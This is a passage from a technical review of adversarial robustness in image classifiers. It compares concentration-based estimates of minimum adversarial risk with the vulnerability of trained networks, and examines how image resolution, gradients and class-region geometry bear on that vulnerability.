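Adding boxes can improve the fit to the sample without improving the estimate. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the expanded error set contained 13.7% of the images used in the search but 18.1% of new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of boxes for which the expanded set contained the smallest share of new images.

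### Flat cuts

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut and grow slowest for some Gaussian distributions. Half-spaces are also easy to measure. If the set consists of all points with w·x + b ≤ 0, the distance from any other point x to the set is

(w·x + b)/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w for ℓ2 and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for ℓ∞. The ε-expansion is another half-space, with the cut moved by ε.

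For ℓ∞, a slow-growing set needs a direction w along which images vary widely but whose weights have a small sum of absolute values. If w has length 1, this sum ranges from 1, when w uses a single pixel value, to √n, when it weights all n values equally. The algorithm starts with the principal components and raises their entries to various powers, with higher powers shifting more of the weight onto the largest entries. For each resulting direction, it places the cut so that a share p of the images lies beyond it. It then keeps the cut for which the expanded set contains the fewest images.

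The researchers first tested both methods on 30,000 Gaussian vectors with 784 independent values, for which the true minimum adversarial risk is known. For an error rate of 5% and an ℓ∞ change of one standard deviation, that minimum is 25.95%. The flat cut gave 26.4% and the boxes gave 89.8%. For an error rate of 50%, the minimum is 84.13%. The flat cut gave 84.18% and the boxes gave 100%. Gaussian data suit flat cuts, so these results don't show that flat cuts are best for photographs, but they do show how far the box method can be from the minimum.

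On real images, flat cuts also gave much lower ℓ∞ estimates.

| Images and norm | ε | Error rate sought | Minimum risk, boxes or balls | Minimum risk, flat cut | Best trained network of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 1% | 2.1% | – | 20.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 3.16 | 1% | 4.2% | 9.7% | – |
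| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 34% (in 2021) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 12.7% | 29.2% | – | 53.0% (in 2018) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% | – |

The last three columns give adversarial risks, and the estimates come from images the search did not use. The ℓ2 cuts come from Gilmer and colleagues' earlier method, which Mahloujifar and colleagues ran for comparison. The trained networks had error rates of about 1% on MNIST, 8% on CIFAR-10 in 2021 and 12.7% on CIFAR-10 in 2018.

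Results on MNIST show how much a conclusion can depend on the family of sets. In a separate run with a slightly higher error rate, the box method estimated a minimum adversarial risk of 8.3% at ε = 0.3. The network of Madry and colleagues had an adversarial risk of 10.7%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that it was close to the best possible. Two years later, the flat cut lowered the estimate to 1.8% at a similar error rate, which left most of the network's vulnerability unexplained.

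### What a slow-growing error set shows

For CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255, the region cut off contained 5.2% of new images, and expanding it by that distance raised the share to 6.3%. So a theorem that uses only the distribution of these images and an error rate of 5% cannot prove that more than about 6.3% of them are vulnerable at this distance. A theorem that also relies on assumptions about the labels or the training method could still give a higher figure.

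The cut does not provide a usable classifier. One could define a classifier that labels every image correctly on one side of the cut and incorrectly on the other, but building it would require knowing the true labels. Prescott and colleagues note that there may be no training method that can produce it.

The estimates also do not show whether the classes are separated. If photographs of cats and dogs were within ε of each other, small changes could switch this imaginary classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". Under the error-region definition, that would not be a failure if the true label had changed too.

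Images have so many dimensions that any estimate from a few thousand of them might seem unreliable. Prescott and colleagues proved that a sample can represent all flat cuts to within δ if it contains on the order of n·ln(n)/δ² images, where n is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.01, that is about 250 million images times an unspecified constant, and the dataset has 60,000.

Counting the new images that fall in a cut's expansion is enough to check that cut. A guarantee for all cuts is needed only to show that no better cut exists. With 30,000 new images, the standard error of an estimate of 6.3% is about 0.14 percentage points, however many pixels the images have. Searching a limited family of cuts, or searching it incompletely, can only make the estimate of the minimum too high. The true minimum is unlikely to be much above 6.3% and could be lower. Better searches can only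 strengthen the conclusion that most of the vulnerability of trained networks is not an unavoidable result of the distribution of images.

### Errors on images that people find ambiguous

A flat cut can give an error set that no sensible classifier would have. For instance, if the cut separates images by overall brightness, the imaginary classifier mislabels every very bright image, however clear it is. Zhang and Evans (2021) argued in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that a realistic estimate must take the labels into account.

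They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The slowest-growing error set lies at the far end of one cloud, away from the other class. Nearly any learning method would classify those points correctly and make its mistakes near the boundary between the clouds.

To find out where real classifiers make mistakes, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined an image's label uncertainty as

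1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

The score runs from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. If 70% of people call an official cat a cat and 20% call it a dog, its score is 0.5. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also reports about 400 images above 1.2, which is impossible if only 2% of 10,000 are above 0.7.)

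The average score is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search with boxes and balls, but accepted only error sets with an average score of at least 0.17. They used half of the test images for the search and the other half to measure the result.

| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Minimum risk at 5% error, any images | Minimum risk at 5% error, ambiguous sets only |
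|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.1% | 16.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8.2% | 17.1% |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the condition raises the estimate by less than two percentage points. It has a larger effect with an assumed error of 8%, about the error rate of the best robust network at the time. At 8/255, it then raises the estimated minimum from about 10% to 18%, compared with 34% for that network.

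Zhang and Evans treat 82% as the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier with 8% error. The search does not prove that limit, because it is a heuristic over a limited family of sets and may have missed an ambiguous set that grows more slowly. Flat cuts had already improved on boxes when labels were ignored. A network with 8% error that reached 85% accuracy under attack would not contradict any theorem.

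The condition also applies only to the average score of the set, so a set can satisfy it even if one image in ten scores 1.7 and the other nine are perfectly clear. Zhang and Evans took the threshold of 0.17 from the errors of existing networks, and a future classifier might make different mistakes.

They suggest that ambiguous images may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but their figures show that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. They let one robust network, by Carmon and colleagues, decline to classify the 2% of test images that scored above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack on the remaining images rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. When it had to classify every test image, the network failed under attack on 40.5% of them. Fewer than 20% of the images scored 0.1 or more, so at least a fifth of all test images were both clear to people and vulnerable.

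### The estimates and the most robust networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 networks in July 2026. The top-ranked networks all used MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The newest network on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so newer networks not listed there may have done better.

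| Images and attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Adversarial risk | Estimated minimum risk at 5% error | The same, ambiguous sets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 12.7% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 37.9% | – | – |

The rankings can differ between sources. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson first on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so the true adversarial risks may be higher than the table shows.

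For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading network has an error rate of 6.4%, slightly above the 5% that the estimates assume. If the flat cut grew in the same proportion from 6.4%, its expansion would contain about 8% of images, a third of the network's adversarial risk. With the ambiguity condition, the estimates are 9% at 5% error and 18% at 8% error, so the estimate for 6.4% is probably between them. For ℓ2 changes of 0.5, the gap is smaller. Ambiguity cannot explain all the remaining failures at 8/255, because at least 4.7% of the test images are clear to people but vulnerable for this network.

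Such comparisons depend on the assumed error rate. An estimate at 5% error cannot fall below 5%, and it does not apply to classifiers that make fewer mistakes. Bunzel reports an accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, an error rate of 0.5%. A 5% error rate is a reasonable assumption for today's most robust networks, which are less accurate, but it would be a poor one if robust training no longer reduced accuracy.

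The estimates also cover only small images. The four datasets measured, MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, contain images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. None of the three studies measured ImageNet, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.13. A classifier that was wrong on only the brightest 21.2% of photographs would have the same error rate as the leading ImageNet network. Changing each pixel by up to 4/255 can raise average brightness by at most 0.016, so only about 25% of photographs would either be misclassified already or become so after such a change, compared with 37.9% for the actual network.

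The gap between the estimates and the networks shows that even the best CIFAR-10 networks are more vulnerable than the error rate and the distribution of images require. Training may still be unable to remove the excess vulnerability, for example because the training data is too scarce or because no method that can run in practice can separate the classes robustly. Earlier gaps did partly close, as accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 47% for the network of Madry and colleagues in 2018 to 66% for the best network in 2021 and 75.3% for the present leader.

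## Image resolution and the number of dimensions

For evenly spread data, the MSE an attacker needs shrinks like 1/n, which might suggest that photographs larger than those in the concentration estimates are more vulnerable. Networks for large photographs are also easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits, but photographs and digits differ in much more than size. The comparison therefore doesn't show that more pixels make vulnerability unavoidable, though people often conclude this. A fair test must change the resolution and keep the content the same.

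### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues ran such a test by replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. The new image shows the same thing with b² times as many values. They proved that this multiplies the limit on robustness by b. If every classifier of the original digits has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε for at least a share p of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has one within bε for at least the same share. The converse also holds. A change of length bε over b²n values has an MSE of (bε)²/(b²n), or ε²/n, so the limit in MSE doesn't change.

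The proof turns a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other. A classifier of large digits can label a small digit if we enlarge the digit first. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, so a change of length ε becomes one of length bε. If a change within ε fools this combined classifier, a change within bε fools the large-digit classifier. In the other direction, a classifier of small digits can label a large digit if we average each block first. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε, so a change within bε can fool this combined classifier only if a change within ε fools the small-digit classifier.

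Shafahi and colleagues attribute the result to the density bound U_c, which they say rises just fast enough to cancel the stronger geometric effect of the added dimensions. Strictly, enlarged digits have no density on the cube, because they fill only a 784-dimensional slice of it. The cube theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the result follows only from the two conversions.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained networks on images of digits at 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels and attacked them with PGD. With ordinary training, the networks for larger images were much easier to fool. The theorem rules out the data as the cause, so they attributed the difference to the training. With adversarial training, the curve of the share of fooled images against ε became twice as wide each time the image's width doubled, so the networks failed at about the same MSE at every size.

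The adversarially trained networks also went abruptly from robust to vulnerable as ε grew, as the cube theorem predicts for evenly spread data. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling does not support this, because even a fragile classifier can show it. Any classifier of small digits can be applied to enlarged ones by first averaging them down to the small size, and its curve then becomes exactly b times as wide. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove the effect of resolution on this dataset.

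Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets with nearly the same number of dimensions but different content. A 56 × 56 MNIST digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it partly to a lower U_c, since photographs vary more than digits and their neighbouring pixels are less alike. That explanation remains unproven, because CIFAR-10 is still far too dense for the cube theorem to guarantee anything. The CIFAR-10 training images are also a much sparser sample of their classes than the MNIST digits are, which makes robust training harder whatever the theoretical limit on robustness.

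### From copied pixels to photographs

A large photograph contains detail that a small version lacks, so enlarging the small version does not recover the original. But the averaging half of the proof still works. Its extension to photographs is derived here and is not in Shafahi and colleagues' paper.

Let y be a photograph with n values, and let A(y) be the smaller image that results from averaging every b × b block in each colour channel. Take any classifier f for the smaller images and define a classifier F for the large ones by F(y) = f(A(y)). If an attacker adds a change δ to y, the smaller image changes by A(δ). In each block, the square of the average change is at most the average of the squared changes. Adding up the blocks gives

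‖A(δ)‖² ≤ ‖δ‖²/b².

The smaller image has n/b² values, so dividing each side of the inequality by its number of values shows that the MSE of A(δ) is at most the MSE of δ. If f labels A(y) correctly under every change with an MSE of up to γ, then F does the same for y.

The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach at a given MSE therefore cannot rise with resolution. It may fall, because the larger image has more detail to use and because averaging cancels changes that vary within a block. For instance, averaging completely removes a fine checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels.

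The argument requires each small image to have the same label as the photograph it comes from. It also requires each small-image value to be a weighted average of large-image values, with no negative weights, and every large-image value to have the same total weight. Block averages meet this second condition, but so do some other ways of resizing, so the sizes need not be whole multiples of each other. The result also holds for ℓ∞, since averaging never increases the largest change. It fails for ℓ0, because an attacker who alters one value in each block changes only 1/b² of the photograph's values but can change every value in the small image.

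None of this contradicts the cube theorem, whose evenly spread data are different at each size. Averaging large images of uniform noise produces nearly even greys rather than small images of uniform noise, and classes made of these greys lie much closer together. Photographs, however, keep most of their contrast when shrunk.

### 192 networks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose volume measurements suggested that image classes are localized, also ran the largest experiment on resolution. They resized the images in three datasets (the photographs of vegetable seeds, the dishes and the AI-generated pictures) to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. At each size they used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of an unmodified CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each architecture had four versions, one each with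 ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and a denoising step, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets.

The researchers attacked every test image that a network had classified correctly and recorded the MSE at which the network's label first changed. The table gives the MSE needed to fool the most robust of the 16 networks on 90% of these images. The last two columns give it as an ℓ2 length.

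| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 (× 10⁻⁵) | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Fall, 64 to 400 | ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 22 times | 0.93 | 1.3 |

In all three datasets, the ℓ2 length of the attack rose with resolution, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that would have kept the MSE constant. The number of values rose 39-fold, so the MSE would have fallen 39-fold if the length had stayed the same. It fell by less than that because the length rose.

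Individual networks varied more. The MSE for an ordinary ResNet-50 fell about 8-fold on Food-30 and 132-fold on ResynthDB, where even the ℓ2 length shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues, such as those that distinguish one AI generator's images from another's.

In a second experiment, the attacker had to produce one chosen wrong label. At 64 × 64, this took on average 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of an attack that could produce any wrong label. At 400 × 400, the ratio was 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but 3.9 for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found these results broadly consistent with their theorem on targeted attacks, in which the ratio approaches 1 as n grows. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for classes as dense as these.

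They concluded that high dimension is a fundamental factor in vulnerability to adversarial examples, but left open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

### Why the trend points to the trained networks

Suppose we put an averaging step in front of the best 64 × 64 network for VegSeed, so that it accepts 400 × 400 photographs. If the two conditions hold, fooling it on 90% of the images it classifies correctly takes an MSE of at least 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times what the best 400 × 400 network withstood. For Food-30 and ResynthDB, the corresponding ratios would be 5.6 and 22. The larger photographs therefore do not make the decline inevitable, and most of it must come from the networks and how the researchers trained them.

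The averaging classifier may be less accurate as a result. Networks for smaller images generally made more mistakes without an attack, and networks for larger images could still have fewer total failures under the very smallest changes. The averaging classifier is also not robust in absolute terms, since an MSE of 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical change of 6.6 grey levels out of 255.

The inference is also open to doubt because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized the originals with bilinear interpolation. In its plain form, this method computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones and ignores the rest, so the 64 × 64 pictures would not be averages of the 400 × 400 ones. A network trained on them might do worse on true averages, and retraining it on true averages would settle the question. The two kinds of small picture look so similar that a 15-fold difference in robustness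 seems unlikely, but the experiment did not test this.

The CLIP networks show that the resizing method can matter. Their encoder always receives a 224 × 224 picture, so they shrink both the 256 × 256 and the 400 × 400 images. If the shrinking were true averaging and everything after it stayed the same, the larger size could not be easier to attack. But on Food-30, the MSE needed to fool the network with ordinary training fell from 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ at the smaller size to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ at the larger. Plain bilinear shrinking from 400 to 224 pixels can nearly triple the MSE of a change if the attacker puts it on the pixels with the most weight. That would be enough to explain the drop, but the small classifier on top of CLIP could also have contributed, because it was trained separately for each size.

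The attack may also overestimate the shortest distance to a wrong label. It changes the image to increase the loss, with no effective limit on the size of the change, and stops at the first wrong label. If it overestimates the distance more at 64 × 64 than at 400 × 400, it exaggerates how much the distance declines as resolution rises. The researchers allowed up to 5,000 steps and tuned the step size, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

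Adversarial training may have been much weaker at high resolution. The attack that made the training examples took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size was the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, no example moved farther than 2 from the original. A change of that length has an MSE of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 but only 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 400 × 400, which is 39 times smaller. This could account for much of the decline among adversarially trained networks, and for the contrast with the enlarged digits, where adversarial training removed the effect. It can't explain all of the decline, because networks with ordinary training declined too.

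### Gradients that grow with the image

One explanation for the decline in ordinary networks starts from how they are set up before training. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers should look for the fault in the classifiers rather than the images. They noted that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher resolution "should help, not hurt". The averaging argument confirms this for the best possible classifier.

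Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. A small ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a small ℓ2 attack of size ε, the loss rises by about ε times the gradient's ordinary length. To compare image sizes fairly, they let the ℓ2 budget grow in proportion to √n, which keeps the MSE fixed.

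A single neuron that adds up n input values with random weights shows the effect. Programmers usually draw the weights with variance 1/n, so that the output stays the same size however many inputs there are. If the pixel values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, the output is typically about 0.5. A typical weight is about 1/√n, and the absolute values of the weights add up to about 0.8√n. An attacker who changes each value by one grey level, or 1/255, can therefore move the output by about 0.35 for a 64 × 64 colour image and by about 2.2 for a 400 × 400 one. Random changes of one grey level would move it by only about 0.004 at either size, because they mostly cancel out.

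Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n growth holds for almost all common deep networks before training, largely regardless of architecture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth proportional to n, but did not account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs rises.

When sensitivity grows like √n, the change per pixel needed for a given effect shrinks like 1/√n, and its MSE shrinks like 1/n. The MSE therefore falls 39-fold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. The cube theorem gives the same rate for evenly spread data, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether geometry or gradients are responsible. Averaging pixels can separate the two explanations. A neuron that averages a 400 × 400 image down to 64 × 64 before applying random weights is no more sensitive than one built for 64 × 64 images. The extra sensitivity comes from giving each pixel its own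 independent weight.

In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. It weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalized large gradients more strongly. For small changes to the image, adversarial training is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty whose strength depends on the size of the attack used in training. This fits the results from both the enlarged digits and the 2026 experiments if adversarial training was strong enough to remove the growth for the digits but too weak to do so in the 2026 experiments.

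They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but severely reduced robustness. They observed strikingly different gradients on training and test images, and suggest that networks may behave more like untrained ones away from the training data. The theory describes only small changes, for which the loss changes almost linearly, but its predictions closely matched their experiments.

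### Isoperimetry in the weights

Concentration can also make a network vulnerable without any assumption about images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves this for untrained networks whose first layer is convolutional, meaning it applies the same weights at every position of the input. Each position holds k numbers, called channels. The network gives one of two labels, depending on the sign of its output.

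The proof fixes any input x and treats the weights as random. Rotating the usual random weights doesn't change their distribution. Rotating the weights has the same effect as rotating the channel lists of x the opposite way. Drawing random weights is therefore like randomly rotating those lists and feeding the result to a fixed network.

In the simplest case, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so half of the rotated copies get each label. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that nearly every copy lies close to copies with the opposite label. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), the output is zero or an input with the opposite label lies within

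τ·‖x‖_sp/√(k − 2)

of x. Here ‖x‖_sp, the spectral norm, lies between ‖x‖/√k and ‖x‖. Daniely proved a weaker version for networks of fixed depth with ReLU units, the most common kind, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

The theorem also covers a fully connected first layer, which treats the whole image as one position with k = n. For a 99% guarantee with such a layer, the distance is 12% of the image's norm at 64 × 64 and 1.9% at 400 × 400. The MSE again falls by a factor of 39.

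For an ordinary convolutional network that reads colour photographs, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A pixel has three channels, but the theorem requires an even number. Even with four channels, the distance for a 99% guarantee would be at least 4.6 times the norm of the image, while reversing the sign of every value takes a change of only twice the norm. More pixels add positions but leave k unchanged, so the theorem does not imply that such networks become more vulnerable as resolution rises.

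Daniely's proof shows that adversarial examples exist but gives no way to find them. For fully connected random networks, he cites an earlier proof by Peter Bartlett and colleagues that a single gradient step is enough to find one. All these results are about untrained networks, whose labels are meaningless. Training changes the weights so that they are no longer random, and it may or may not remove the weakness.

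### How much of the cube each class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the cause in trained networks. They studied the region of the cube that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then computed the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the samples vary in. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and n if the variance is spread equally over all n directions.

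For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of each class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the ratio for the photographs in a class was about 10. For an ImageNet network, the regions had ratios over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP's regions had similarly high ratios, even the region for a prompt of random letters. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more accurate under attack. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that a region that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image, and that robustness requires regions with far fewer dimensions.

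The correlation does not establish causation. If a few gradient steps are enough to make the network confidently classify noise as a cat, the resulting samples are still mostly noise and vary in almost every direction. The participation ratio then partly measures how easily small changes alter the network's classification, which is what needs explaining.

A geometric model that treats a class region as an ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space does not predict small attacks. As the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The smaller value corresponds to a distance of about 7.1, which is 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

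A class region can also extend in nearly every direction without making a classifier fragile. The classifier that averages 400 × 400 photographs down to 64 × 64 ignores 467,712 of the 480,000 dimensions, so an attacker can change an image along any of those directions, as far as the limits on pixel values allow, without changing the label. Yet the classifier withstands changes at least as large, measured by MSE, as the 64 × 64 network inside it does.
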